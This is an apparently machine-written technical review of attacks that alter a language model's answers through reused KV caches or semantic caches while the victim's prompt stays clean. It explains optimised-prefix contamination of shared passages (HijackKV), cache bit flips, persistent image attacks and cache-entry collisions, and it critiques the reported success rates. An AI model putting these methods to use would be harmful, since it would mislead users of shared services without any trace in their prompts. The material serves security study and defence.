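# Attacks that steer a language model without appearing in the victim's prompt

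## How a model's stored state depends on earlier text

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything it has processed so far. In most attacks on such models, an attacker puts an instruction into a prompt, a web page or a retrieved document, and the instruction is still in the input when the model produces its answer. In a smaller family of attacks, the model processes the malicious content, here called the transient input, in an earlier step, and the content is gone from the input by the time the model answers. The internal state that the model computed while the transient input was present remains. Often that state belongs to harmless-looking text that came after the transient input, called the carrier text. If a system reuses the state for a later user, that user's answer can change even though their prompt contains nothing malicious.

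These attacks rest on an ordinary property of language models: the numbers a model stores for a word depend on the words before it.

### Attention and the KV cache

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then updates that vector in a series of layers. Nearly all current models follow the transformer design, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which lets one token's vector take in information from the vectors of others.

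Each layer multiplies the current vector of token *i* by three learned matrices and so obtains a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The layer then compares the query of token *i* with the keys of all tokens up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{t\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

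Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector, and the weights for each token add up to 1. For all tokens at once, the computation is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, the formula in Vaswani's paper, with later positions blocked out. The layer adds the result to its input vector, so the new vector combines the token's own content with a mixture of what preceded it. Real models run many such computations in parallel in every layer.

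Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, because the sums stop at *i*. Attention is the only component that mixes information between tokens. Every other component, including the step that produces queries, keys and values, works on each position separately (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*).

A model processes a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel, computes keys and values for every token in every layer, and produces the first token of its answer. In the second phase, it generates the rest one token at a time, using the keys and values of all the tokens before each new one. Later text cannot change these earlier keys and values, so the model can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. It then computes a query,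 a key and a value for only the newest token, although it must still compare the new query with every stored key.

The cache saves a lot of computation but takes up a lot of memory. Kwon and colleagues put the cache of a 13-billion-parameter model at 800 KB per token, or about 1.6 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens. Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) report in *CacheBlend* that prefill for a 4,000-token input on a single A40 graphics processor takes three seconds with a 34-billion-parameter model and six seconds with a 70-billion-parameter model. Faster hardware has shortened these times, but inputs have also grown, and operators have a clear reason to keep a cache after a request ends and reuse it for the next one.

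### A two-layer example

Suppose that each token's vector is a single number, that a layer's values are these numbers, and that attention weights are always equal. This example leaves out normalisation and the feed-forward steps, which do not mix tokens. Token B has the value 2 and either stands alone or follows a token A whose value is 0 or 4. Layer 1 adds to B the average of the values up to and including B.

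| Text before B | B's value in layer 1 | B's state after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A with value 0 | 2 | 2 + (2+0)/2 = 3 |
| A with value 4 | 2 | 2 + (2+4)/2 = 5 |

Layer 2 computes B's next key and value from the number in the last column, so they differ from row to row even though B is the same word each time.

If A has the value 4 and we delete it along with its cache entries, B's entry in layer 2 still depends on the 5. The deletion removes A's keys and values but doesn't rerun the step in which B incorporated A's value.

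A further token, C, shows the effect on later text. C has the value 2 and comes directly after B once A has gone, so the visible text is "B C" in every case. In layer 1, C averages B's value and its own, both 2, and adds the result to its own value to reach 4. In layer 2, it averages its own 4 with the cached value for B and adds the result to 4. If the cached value is 5, C ends at 4 + (5+4)/2 = 8.5. If it is 3, C ends at 7.5. A model that processed "B C" from scratch would get 8.

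The middle column of the table is constant, and the same holds in real models, because the first layer computes its keys and values from the token's own starting vector, before any attention has taken place. The content of the preceding text therefore cannot affect them, but its length can, because it determines the token's position. The original transformer adds a code for the position to the starting vector, while many current models instead rotate each key by an angle that depends on the position. From the second layer on, the keys and values also depend on the content of the preceding text.

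*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) names the two kinds of stored state. A conditioned cache is what a model computes for a passage that follows another passage, and a plain cache is what it computes for the same passage in isolation. Subtracting the plain cache from the conditioned one leaves a residual that reflects the preceding text. In the example, B's plain state is 4, its conditioned states are 3 and 5, and the residuals are −1 and +1. Anyone who knew the rules of this small model could work out A's value from B's state alone. A real residual spreads over thousands of numbers in dozens of layers, and no simple rule recovers the missing text from it, but it can still affect how the model processes later tokens.

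### Exact-prefix and position-independent reuse

The most common method of reusing a cache across requests requires the new prompt to begin with exactly the same tokens as an old one. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* illustrates this with two sentences that both open with "The quick brown fox". Once the server has processed one of them, it can reuse the states of those four words and start computing where the other sentence diverges. This method is mainly useful for fixed instructions that an application puts before every user's request.

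How a server checks that two prompts begin the same way affects safety. The open-source serving engine vLLM divides the token sequence into blocks and gives each block a hash, a short fingerprint. According to the project's documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching*, each block's hash is computed from its own tokens and the previous block's hash, so a match on the third block implies a match on the first two. Only full blocks count, so with blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one reuses eight. The hash also covers things other than text tokens that alter the computation, such as an attached image or a small add-on to the model's weights. OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching likewise requires the entire beginning of the prompt to match in its commercial service, including hidden instructions and tool definitions. According to the guide,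 the service stores the keys and values, "not the tokens themselves".

Under this condition, the reused states equal those of a fresh computation because of the two features of attention above. The shared beginning has the same tokens in the same positions, so its vectors are the same in both computations when they enter layer 1. Each token's update uses only tokens at or before its own position, all of which lie inside the shared beginning, so vectors that match on entering a layer also match on leaving it. They therefore match at every layer. In *HijackKV*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this result as an exact identity and conclude that a user's own input fully determines what such a cache returns.

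In practice, the identity holds only up to small numerical error, because graphics processors round their results and the rounding can vary with how the server groups requests. It also depends on correct matching, and two different texts with the same fingerprint would break it. According to vLLM's documentation, older versions did not rule out such collisions. Since version 0.11, the default has been SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody knows a practical way to produce a collision. With these two caveats, the documentation's description of prefix caching as "almost a free lunch" seems fair as far as the model's answers go.

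Exact-prefix reuse saves little processing when prompts consist of several documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a database for passages relevant to the user's question and places them before the question in the prompt. It usually stores the material in chunks of a set length. Yao and colleagues use 128 tokens in one experiment and 512 in others. A question about who in the IT department proposed a project at the last staff meeting may require a staff list, a project description and the minutes, while another question may require the same staff list with different documents. Only the first chunk can count as a shared prefix, so the server must process the others again, even if it has processed them many times before.

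With position-independent reuse, the server can reuse a stored chunk's states wherever the chunk appears in a new prompt, regardless of what precedes it. Correcting for the new position takes little computation, since one further rotation is enough in models that rotate their keys. But the chunk's tokens also attend to earlier tokens, so the argument about layers no longer holds when those earlier tokens change. *QCFuse* (2026), a proposal for speeding up retrieval systems, expresses this mismatch as an inequality between the cache assembled from chunks and the cache produced by a full prefill.

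| | Exact-prefix reuse | Position-independent reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The new prompt begins with the same tokens | The same chunk occurs anywhere in the new prompt |
| Text before the reused part | Identical | May differ, or be absent |
| Reused states against a fresh computation | Equal, up to rounding | In general different from layer 2 on |
| Prompt with several documents | Reuse ends at the first difference | Reuse covers every stored chunk |

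Zhang and colleagues put various prefixes before a text segment and compared its cache with that of the bare segment. The keys deviated by roughly 50% on average and the values by roughly 25%. The keys may have deviated more because a prefix also moves the segment to later positions, which models with rotary position embeddings record in the keys but not in the values. In a separate test, they added noise to a cache and found that a deviation of about 20% was enough to change the model's next-token predictions. Because the noise was random, this test shows that deviations of this size affect the output, but not that anyone can choose the direction of the change.

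### Where stored chunks come from, and who shares them

A chunk's cache in a position-independent system may be plain or conditioned, depending on how the operator fills the store. *EPIC* (2024), which formally defined position-independent caching, compares the process to compiling and linking a program. In the compile step, the system runs each chunk through the model by itself, as if it started at position zero, and saves the result. In the link step, it joins the saved pieces with the user's question. Chunks prepared this way have plain caches, which are not influenced by any other text, including the text that precedes them in the new prompt.

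Other designs also collect caches while serving requests. In the system of Yao and colleagues, the engine computes the states for any chunk missing from the store and saves them for later. If other text stood before the chunk in that request, the saved cache is conditioned on that text. A later prompt that reuses the cache will then be influenced by text it does not contain, which an attacker can exploit.

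A request can also reuse states computed from another user's text. Many services keep a common cache for all their users, because caching helps more when more people send the same system instructions, company handbook or public web page. According to Zhang and colleagues, vLLM shares caches in this way by default. Operators can divide the cache. vLLM accepts a "salt", a string that enters the fingerprint of the first block, so that only requests with the same salt can use each other's states, and OpenAI offers a key that separates groups of requests. With exact-prefix reuse, sharing can still leak information, because a fast response suggests that somebody else has sent the same text, but the stored states are the same as those the new prompt would have produced. Position-independent reuse does not guarantee that the states match.

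### Selective recomputation

Engineers first noticed the mismatch as a loss of accuracy. Yao and colleagues give an example in which a model must say how many more World Cup goals Lionel Messi has scored than Cristiano Ronaldo, using one chunk of text on each player's career. The model answered correctly when it processed both chunks together. When the chunks' caches were computed separately and joined end to end, it rambled and missed the answer. They attribute the failure to the second chunk's tokens never having attended to the first chunk.

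The usual remedy is selective recomputation, in which the server recalculates the states of some tokens in their new context and keeps the rest. CacheBlend, a system built by Yao and colleagues, does this layer by layer. The server computes new queries, keys and values for the selected tokens, replaces their old keys and values, and lets these tokens attend to the complete mixed cache. Ideally the server would select the tokens whose stored states deviate most from the correct ones, but finding the correct states would require the full prefill that the method is meant to avoid. In practice, tokens with a large deviation in one layer tend to have one in the next. CacheBlend therefore processes all tokens in the first layer, keeps somewhat more candidates than it needs, and narrows them down in later layers, to about 15% on average.

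On three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this brought answer quality to within 0.01 to 0.03 points of a full prefill (on scales from 0 to 1) and cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3. The recalculation need not add any delay, because the server does it while fetching the next layer's cache from disk. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a context of 4,000 tokens, the recalculation took 3 milliseconds per layer and the fetch took 16.

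*EPIC* traces the loss of accuracy to a different cause. Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what they are. These tokens are called an attention sink, and each chunk compiled alone has one at its start. A prompt that joins five such chunks therefore has five sinks, which draw attention away from the passage with the answer. LegoLink, the method in *EPIC*, recalculates only the first few tokens of each chunk after the first one. Recalculating two tokens per chunk kept the loss of accuracy within 7% and produced the first output token up to three times sooner than CacheBlend. The tests covered six datasets of 200 cases each, on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *EPIC* concludes that the missing attention between chunks, which Yao and colleagues emphasized, matters less than they thought, because the question and the answer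 can still attend to every chunk. That may well be right for ordinary questions, though the evidence comes from small models.

A comparison by Zhang and colleagues includes runs without an attack, in which 30% of the context came from the cache. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.73 with a full prefill and 0.58 with unrepaired reuse. Recalculating a tenth of the reused tokens raised the score to 0.66 with LegoLink and 0.68 with CacheBlend. Choosing that tenth at random gave 0.63, so careful selection accounts for only part of the recovery.

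Both methods keep most of the old states. CacheBlend keeps about 85% of them, and LegoLink with two tokens keeps 510 in a chunk of 512. The recalculated states also depend on the old ones, because the selected tokens attend to a cache that still consists mainly of stored entries. In the example, the model computed token C afresh after A had gone, but C still came out at 8.5 instead of 8 because it attended to B's old state. The remaining influence of the old states hardly affects accuracy on benign text. Neither method was designed as a defence, so whether recalculation also works as one is a separate question.

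A variant of LegoLink makes harmless use of the fact that removed text can still affect a model's stored state. During compilation, the system puts four dummy tokens in front of each chunk, runs the model on the combined text, and then discards the dummies' keys and values. Because the dummies served as the attention sink, the chunk's own first tokens do not become one, and the server can join such chunks without recalculating anything. *EPIC* reports that accuracy held up well. The dummy tokens appear in no later prompt and have no entries in the cache, but they still improve the answers because the model computed the chunk's states with them in context.

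### Compaction

Long conversations raise a related problem because the cache grows with every turn. Compaction shortens the history, and its effect on stored state depends heavily on the method. One method replaces the old turns with a written summary. This changes the tokens in the prompt, which can prevent cache reuse from the first changed token onward, according to OpenAI's guide. The model has to process the summary afresh, and the stored states of the replaced turns are no longer used. Anything from those turns can carry over only through the text of the summary, where a reader could in principle find it.

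The alternative is to shrink the cache. Some of the methods that Zhang and colleagues list keep only the first and most recent tokens, and others drop the entries that have received little attention so far. The remaining entries don't change. If such a method discards A and keeps B, B's cached state still reflects A. The cached value is 5, but a fresh run over the remaining text would give 4.

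## Which attacks leave the victim's prompt clean

Most ways to change a language model's answer put something into the prompt. An attack has to pass three tests to count as one that works through stored material.

- Separate step: the malicious content or the tampering acts in an earlier step than the one that produces the victim's answer, or in an operation of its own.
- Clean prompt: the victim's prompt contains none of the malicious content when the model produces the answer.
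- Retained influence: the effect reaches the victim through something the system kept from processing a request, either internal state such as a KV cache or a finished result such as a stored answer.

The prompt here means the whole sequence on which the system bases its answer, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents and earlier turns of the conversation. Text is still part of the prompt if the server loads its keys and values from storage. An input that later tokens can no longer attend to is not part of the prompt, even if the software keeps a placeholder for it. Whether text appears on the user's screen does not affect whether it counts as part of the prompt.

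### Five families

In *HijackKV*, the attacker sends a request that puts a specially constructed prefix before a passage other people also use, such as a company's FAQ. A system with position-independent reuse later gives the passage's conditioned cache to other users without the prefix. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot read or change the cache, the model's weights or the victim's prompt, but the attacker must know that the service reuses caches across users in this way. The attack applies less well to systems that store only plain caches.

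In attacks through discarded reasoning, the attacker uses an ordinary chat to lead the model into misleading reasoning and a response that states the wrong conclusion. The system drops the reasoning but keeps the response and its conditioned cache for later questions. In the design Zhu and colleagues study, users decide whether to save a response to the shared store, so the attacker has some control over what goes in. These attacks only partly pass the clean-prompt test, because the saved response still contains the attacker's answer. They belong in the class because the conditioned cache misled every tested model more often than a plain cache of the same response did, so the missing reasoning had an effect of its own.

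An image can also influence a conversation after it has been removed. In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) slightly alter an image's pixels so that the model behaves normally until the user asks a particular question, such as which stock to buy. By then the model can no longer attend to the image. The attacker needs the model's weights to compute the changes, but controls nothing in the conversation except the image, which could come from a web page or a document. The trigger is an ordinary question in the victim's own words, so the prompt is still clean.

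An attacker who alters the cache directly needs no malicious text. *CacheTrap* (2025) describes an attack that flips a single bit in a cached value while the model is handling the victim's request. It passes the separate-step test because the bit flip is a separate operation outside the model's input. Other attacks that Zhang and colleagues review overwrite whole segments of a cache with states computed from text on another topic, or add noise to the stored keys. All of these attacks require the ability to write to the server's memory or disturb it.

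A variant of direct alteration is possible when several models work together and exchange caches. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) examines a system in which specialist models each hold part of the evidence and send a coordinating model a short written statement together with their full KV cache. An attacker who controls a specialist or intercepts the transfer can alter the cache and leave the statement plausible. The weakest attacker in the paper's threat model is a specialist that simply puts a falsehood in its written statement. This attack fails the clean-prompt test because the coordinator receives the falsehood as text in its input.

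In the remaining family of attacks, the stored material is intact but comes from the wrong request. Some services use a semantic cache, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, notes that Azure, Amazon Web Services and Alibaba already deploy such caches. The service converts each question to a vector and uses it to look up stored answers. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), the attacker writes a query whose vector nearly matches that of the victim's question, so the victim receives the answer stored for the attacker. In an agent, a system that acts through software tools, the stored item can be a plan with tool calls, which the agent then carries out. The language model may never process the victim's prompt, so the retained-influence test has to include finished results.

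*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) presents a borderline case. Serving engines such as vLLM keep a table of which cache blocks belong to which request. A hardware fault that changes one entry in this table can make the victim's request read a block computed from the attacker's text. The attacker needs much the same access as for direct alteration, but the attack fits better with the wrong-entry family because no stored key or value changes and the victim receives a valid cache entry from another request. The paper also describes the reverse, in which the attacker's request reads one of the victim's blocks. This leaks the victim's information but doesn't change the victim's answer, so it falls outside the class.

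| Family | What is transient | What the system retains | Access the attacker needs | Is the victim another user? | Text that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated shared text | A prefix in the attacker's request | Conditioned cache of the shared passage | Ordinary requests, and a model on which to design the prefix | Yes | The shared passage, unchanged |
| Discarded reasoning | Misleading reasoning | Conditioned cache of the response | Ordinary requests, and the option to save a response | Yes | The response, including the wrong answer |
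| Input removed from the same conversation | An image | States of the later turns or of a summary | Control of the image, and the model's weights | The user whose conversation took in the image | The conversation, or the system's instructions, a summary and later turns |
| Direct alteration | The act of tampering | The altered cache | A way to change the server's memory, or control of a component that handles caches | Usually | All the original text |
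| Wrong entry | The attacker's request | A valid cache entry or finished answer from that request | Ordinary requests, or a hardware fault in the block table | Yes | The victim's prompt |

The failure behind wrong-entry attacks can also happen by accident. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) considers groups of servers that share a store of caches but run different versions of a model's weights, or hold them at different numerical precision. If the lookup key omits that difference, a normal request can retrieve states that belong to another configuration, which may make the answer less accurate.

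Wang and colleagues classify attacks differently in their comparison of active attacks. They group prompt injection with cache collisions, because both enter through interfaces that any user can reach, and put hardware faults in a separate group. This division is sensible for someone choosing defences, since better hashing can prevent a collision in the lookup but does nothing against a fault in memory. However, the first group mixes attacks that leave the victim's prompt clean with attacks that don't.

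### Cases that fail a test

Prompt injection does not leave the victim's prompt clean, because the application copies the instruction hidden in an email or a web page into the prompt before the model answers. The original Visual Memory Injection attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which Dobre and colleagues extended, doesn't either. Like their version, it uses an altered image that has no effect until a particular question, but the image stays in the conversation throughout. When Dobre and colleagues masked the image before the question, the original attack never produced its target answer. Two images that look the same to a person can therefore differ in whether they leave the prompt clean, depending on what the attacker optimised them to do.

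Invisible text does not leave the victim's prompt clean either, because the hidden characters are still in it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes tag characters that match the English letters but do not show up in most interfaces. The security company Trend Micro gives the example of a question about the capital of France followed by an invisible instruction. The user sees only the question, but the prompt sent to the model contains both, and some models can interpret the hidden part.

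Poisoned documents and poisoned agent memories come closer to leaving the prompt clean. The attacker plants the material before the victim asks anything, sometimes long before, and the system stores it as text or as a record that it turns back into text. When the system retrieves the material, the malicious content enters the victim's prompt. Zhu and colleagues distinguish their own attack from this group on that ground, although the answer they leave in the saved response makes the difference less clear than they suggest.

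Whether an attack passes the tests depends more on what a planted document contains than on the fact that it was planted. Zhang and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker could use retrieval poisoning to bring a harmless shared passage into more prompts, which would give the passage's contaminated cache more chances to affect the model. This attack would still pass all the tests, since the retrieved text is benign and the influence comes from the cached state.

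Backdoored weights fail the retained-influence test because the influence is part of the model and does not come from anything the system kept from an earlier request. An attacker typically creates a backdoor by manipulating training so that the model associates a trigger phrase with behaviour the attacker chose. Many backdoors also fail the clean-prompt test, because the trigger phrase has to be in the prompt.

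An attacker can also flip bits in the weights of a model that is already running. Wang and colleagues cite one such attack, TFL, which steers a model towards chosen answers on selected prompts. The prompt is clean and the tampering is a separate operation, so TFL differs from *CacheTrap* only in that it alters the weights instead of the KV cache. Changed weights affect later requests until the operator reloads the model, and an integrity check can compare them with a known good copy. A KV cache is usually short-lived, and it has no fixed reference copy because its contents depend on the prompt.

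The hardest case to classify is a hidden prefix that an operator keeps permanently as cached state. *KV Graft Steering*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, demonstrates this with a small Qwen model. Its author invented an operation called "zorp", in which zorp(*a*, *b*) equals *a* times *b* plus twice *a*. He ran the definition through the model once, froze the resulting keys and values, and placed them before a prompt that asked only for zorp of 9 and 4. The model correctly answered 54. Without the definition, it made up a word problem about areas.

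The definition is part of the prompt in precomputed form, though the prompt may seem clean because the definition appears nowhere in the text the user submits. The model still uses the definition's keys and values and can attend to every word of it. A malicious text in its place would fail the clean-prompt test. It would also fail the separate-step test, since it would keep affecting the model directly while it answered.

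The original poster at first thought the frozen version might be stronger than the same words pasted visibly. In a list-writing task, the frozen version produced a list in all three runs, while the visible version did so in one. Someone replying in the thread found two flaws in the comparison. The two versions split the text into different tokens, and the visible version recomputed the whole sequence at every step instead of using a cache. After the replier removed both differences, the frozen prefix and an ordinary cached prompt produced identical output in all four 400-token runs. Four runs on one small model are limited evidence, but the result matches the prediction from the argument for exact-prefix reuse.

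### What "no trace" can mean

An earlier title of *CacheTrap* described an attack "without leaving any traces in inputs or weights". That is a fair description of a flipped bit in the cache. A claim that such attacks leave no traces anywhere would go far beyond the evidence, especially for the families that begin with an ordinary request.

In the attack on shared text, the attacker sends the malicious prefix to the service as text in their own request. They can do the trial and error on a private copy of a model, so the service may receive the prefix only once, but an operator who logs requests will still have a record of it. Attackers may also want to check beforehand whether the shared passage already has a cache entry. Each check is another request, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can add or displace entries.

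Attacks that use discarded reasoning can leave a longer record, because the attacker's prompts, the misleading reasoning and the saved response all pass through the system, sometimes over several rounds of conversation. A system that drops the reasoning from its reusable store may still have it in a log. Zhu and colleagues suggest inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache before saving the cache, while that text is still available.

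When an attack uses an altered image, the record of it is in the victim's conversation, and the attacker may not have an account with the service. Someone who finds the image later may see nothing wrong with it, because the changes to the pixels are so small.

A semantic cache may hold the attacker's query next to the stored answer. *LaCache* (2026), which tests defences for such caches, reports that the query in a key-collision attack can be an unrelated question with an optimised string attached, and that a language model easily detects the mismatch when it compares this query with the victim's question. In *BlockJack*, the attacker's text is in another request on the same server.

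Direct alteration of the cache leaves the least written evidence. The cached values differ from those the visible text would have produced, but this evidence disappears when the server frees the memory. In Brito and Baquero's system, a cryptographic check can show that somebody replaced a cache after a specialist sent it, but not that the specialist produced a malicious cache in the first place.

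An operator may be unable to explain a wrong answer even with a complete log. A victim who complains can supply only a clean prompt, and if the operator reruns that prompt without the stored material, the model will probably answer normally. To find the cause, the operator would also need to know which stored entry the victim's request used and which earlier request produced that entry.

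## Prefixes that alter the stored state of shared text

In HijackKV (Zhang et al., July 2026), one user's request alters the stored state of a passage that other users also send.

### From the attacker's request to the victim's answer

Suppose many prompts to a company's assistant contain the same FAQ passage, which says customers can return goods within 30 days. An attacker wants the assistant to tell other customers that the limit is 14 days.

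1. The attacker sends a request with a specially constructed prefix, followed by the FAQ passage word for word.
2. The server runs a prefill on the whole request. The passage's tokens attend to the prefix, so their keys and values depend on it from the second layer on.
3. The server divides the request into chunks and stores each chunk's states under a fingerprint of that chunk's own tokens. The passage gets the same fingerprint as it would without the prefix.
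4. Another customer asks how long they have to return a jacket, and the application adds the FAQ passage to the prompt. The server finds the passage's fingerprint in its store and loads the conditioned cache.
5. The model processes the question while attending to the altered keys and values, and answers "14 days".

At step 4, the server does not load the prefix's own states, even if it still holds them, because nothing in the victim's prompt matches the prefix. In the two-layer example, the prefix is token A, the passage is B and the question is C.

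The weakness is in the lookup at step 3. An exact-prefix cache would give the passage a different fingerprint when it follows the attacker's prefix. A position-independent cache leaves the preceding text out of the fingerprint so that it can reuse a chunk in a new place, but the stored states still depend on that text.

The attacker optimises the prefix on a local model with a gradient-guided token search. The goal is to make the chosen wrong answer as likely as possible when the model answers the expected question from the passage's conditioned cache.

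The deviations described earlier, about 50% in the keys and 25% in the values, could allow such an attack, since random noise of 20% was enough to change the model's predictions. Part of the deviation in the keys may disappear when the server corrects for the passage's new position, but the deviation in the values alone is still above 20%. The success rates indicate whether an attacker can steer the change towards a chosen answer.

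### The test set-up

Zhang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets: HotpotQA and SQuAD (general knowledge), MedQA (medical exams), and PubMedQA (biomedical research). Each question came with a correct answer and a context that contained it. A language model then supplied a wrong answer as the attacker's target. This was the opposite answer for yes-or-no questions, one of the wrong options for multiple-choice questions, and an answer of the same type as the correct one for open questions, such as a different city.

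The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B, which each have about 8 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model to answer strictly from the context and in no more than three words. Short answers are easy to score. Requiring the model to answer from the context makes it depend more on text that the attacker has partly contaminated, so the success rates might be lower for an assistant that also draws on its own knowledge.

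In the default setting, 30% of the victim's context came from the contaminated cache, in chunks of 32 tokens. The simulated server either reused the stored states without repair or recalculated a tenth of them, chosen at random, by LegoLink or by CacheBlend. The attacker had an exact copy of the victim's model, which is realistic if the service runs an open-weight model but not if the model's developer keeps the weights private.

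### What the 94% measures

The paper's abstract reports an average success rate of 94% "in a single attempt". The experiments measure an untargeted success rate, which counts answers that differ from the one the model gave without an attack, and a targeted success rate, which counts only those that also match the attacker's choice.

Across 48 combinations of three models, four datasets and four ways of handling the cache, the average success rate is 94.3% for untargeted attacks and 90.3% for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular false answer. The headline figure matches the untargeted rate, which is the weaker measure. The targeted rate rises to 96% if the server doesn't recalculate anything.

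| Dataset | Accuracy with full prefill | Accuracy with unrepaired reuse, no attack | Untargeted success rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.59 | 94% | 92% |
| SQuAD | 0.76 | 0.61 | 94% | 88% |
| MedQA | 0.71 | 0.55 | 95% | 91% |
| PubMedQA | 0.94 | 0.73 | 94% | 90% |

The accuracies are averages over the three models, and the success rates are averages over the models and the four ways of handling the cache.

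The middle columns show that reuse changes many answers even without an attacker, which is a problem for the untargeted rate. The drop from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA means that at least 30 of the 200 questions went from correct to wrong. The other combinations show similar losses. Such losses also occur outside the simulated server. *CacheWeave* (2026), a proposal for more accurate reuse, found that neither selective recomputation nor special training consistently restored the accuracy of a full prefill.

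How much this matters depends on which attack-free answer Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. They give that answer the same symbol as the one they scored for accuracy, and their accuracy figures vary with the caching method. This suggests that they compared each attacked answer with an attack-free answer produced under the same method, so the ordinary damage from reuse wouldn't count as a success. Even so, the untargeted rate lacks a control showing how often an answer changes when harmless text, instead of the attacker's prefix, precedes the passage during caching. If that happens often, part of the 94% has little to do with the attack.

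The targeted rate is more robust because an accidental change rarely produces the attacker's answer to an open question. An accidental change can easily produce the attacker's answer to a yes-or-no question, since any switch from one answer to the other counts as a targeted success. PubMedQA consists mainly of yes-or-no questions, so its figures are weaker evidence of how precisely the attacker can control the answer.

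### Comparison with simpler prefixes

A test with simpler prefixes provides better evidence that the optimised prefix matters. It used HotpotQA and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prefix in the attacker's request | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0% |
| A short instruction to give the target answer | 17.5% |
| A longer passage of misinformation | 23.5% |
| Optimised prefix | 100% |

The random prefix was as long as the optimised one but never led to the attacker's answer in 200 questions, so disturbing the passage's cache is not enough to produce that answer. Zhang and colleagues report only targeted rates here. The missing control is an untargeted rate for the random prefix, meaning how often it led to any wrong answer.

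The model gave the attacker's answer to 35 of the 200 questions when the prefix was a readable instruction, and to 47 when it was readable misinformation. Neither prefix appeared in the victim's prompt, so ordinary sentences can influence a later answer through the stored state of other text. They did so far less reliably than an optimised prefix about a third as long as the misinformation.

The attacker has to prepare the prefix for an expected question, and users will word that question differently. Zhang and colleagues had each HotpotQA question rephrased in five ways and still measured a targeted success rate of 94%, with a spread of 2.6 points, which is good evidence that the exact wording doesn't matter. But all the rephrasings were requests for the same fact, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user asks something else about the same passage.

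They also tried the attack on code, contaminating the cache of shared skill files, which hold reusable material for a coding agent, so that the model would begin its program with nonsense. This worked in 98% of cases when the model chose its words with little randomness and in 92% at the highest randomness setting. They call this a real-world evaluation, but they ran it offline on HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. Spoiling a program is also easier than making the model write a particular faulty one.

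The paper's only complete example gives some reason for caution about its data. The question is which of two people was born first, but the normal answer is "Fujioka" and the attacker's is "Tokyo". Both are places, and they fit a different question about the band described in the context. This is most likely a mistake in assembling the example, which would not affect the tables. Independent results have been weaker, though. Zhu and colleagues measured only 2% to 68% for HijackKV in nine settings of their own.

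### How much of the context the attacker needs

A victim's prompt may contain several documents, only one of which has a contaminated cache. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the share of the context that came from that cache, again with HotpotQA and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the targeted success rate for each share, with the accuracy without an attack in brackets. Full prefill scored 0.73.

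| Share of context from the cache | Unrepaired reuse | LegoLink | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% (0.64) | 53% (0.73) | 71% (0.72) |
| 20% | 93% (0.61) | 78% (0.71) | 78% (0.71) |
| 30% | 100% (0.58) | 85% (0.66) | 89% (0.68) |
| 40% | 100% (0.46) | 91% (0.63) | 93% (0.65) |
| 50% | 100% (0.38) | 96% (0.61) | 99% (0.60) |

Unrepaired reuse, at the bottom of the table, is not a realistic target because accuracy there is about half that of a full prefill without any attack, and an operator would probably notice. The top row is more worrying. When a tenth of the context comes from the cache and CacheBlend repairs it, accuracy is almost unchanged, but the attacker still gets the chosen answer in 71% of cases. An operator who checks the system only on benign questions would see no sign of a problem.

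The paper's text and table differ slightly on this result. The text gives an average targeted rate of 67% when the server recalculates 30% of the reused tokens, which would leave only 7% of the context contaminated. The table gives the recalculation as 10%, and the four rates in its first column, including one for random recalculation, average 67%. The contaminated share was therefore 9% with recalculation and 10% without it, so attackers need slightly more of the context than the text implies.

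Chunk size made little difference. As chunks grew from 32 to 512 tokens, unrepaired reuse stayed at 100%, and the targeted rate never fell below 84% with any method of recalculation. Larger chunks can reduce the effect a little because the server computes the start and end of the contaminated passage afresh if they don't fill a whole chunk.

### Transfer to other models

In all the results so far, the attacker has a copy of the victim's model. Zhang and colleagues also optimised prefixes on Llama-3.1-8B and used them against other models. The rates below are averages on HotpotQA over the four ways of handling the cache.

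| Victim's model | Accuracy without reuse | Untargeted success rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 92% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 90% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 88% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 65% | 39% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.88 | 75% | 37% |

The targeted rate was 92% on Llama-3.1-8B itself and 37% on Llama-3.3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. The lower rate is still serious, since one success can affect everyone who asks the same question. But in about half of the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's answer changed, it did not change to what the attacker wanted.

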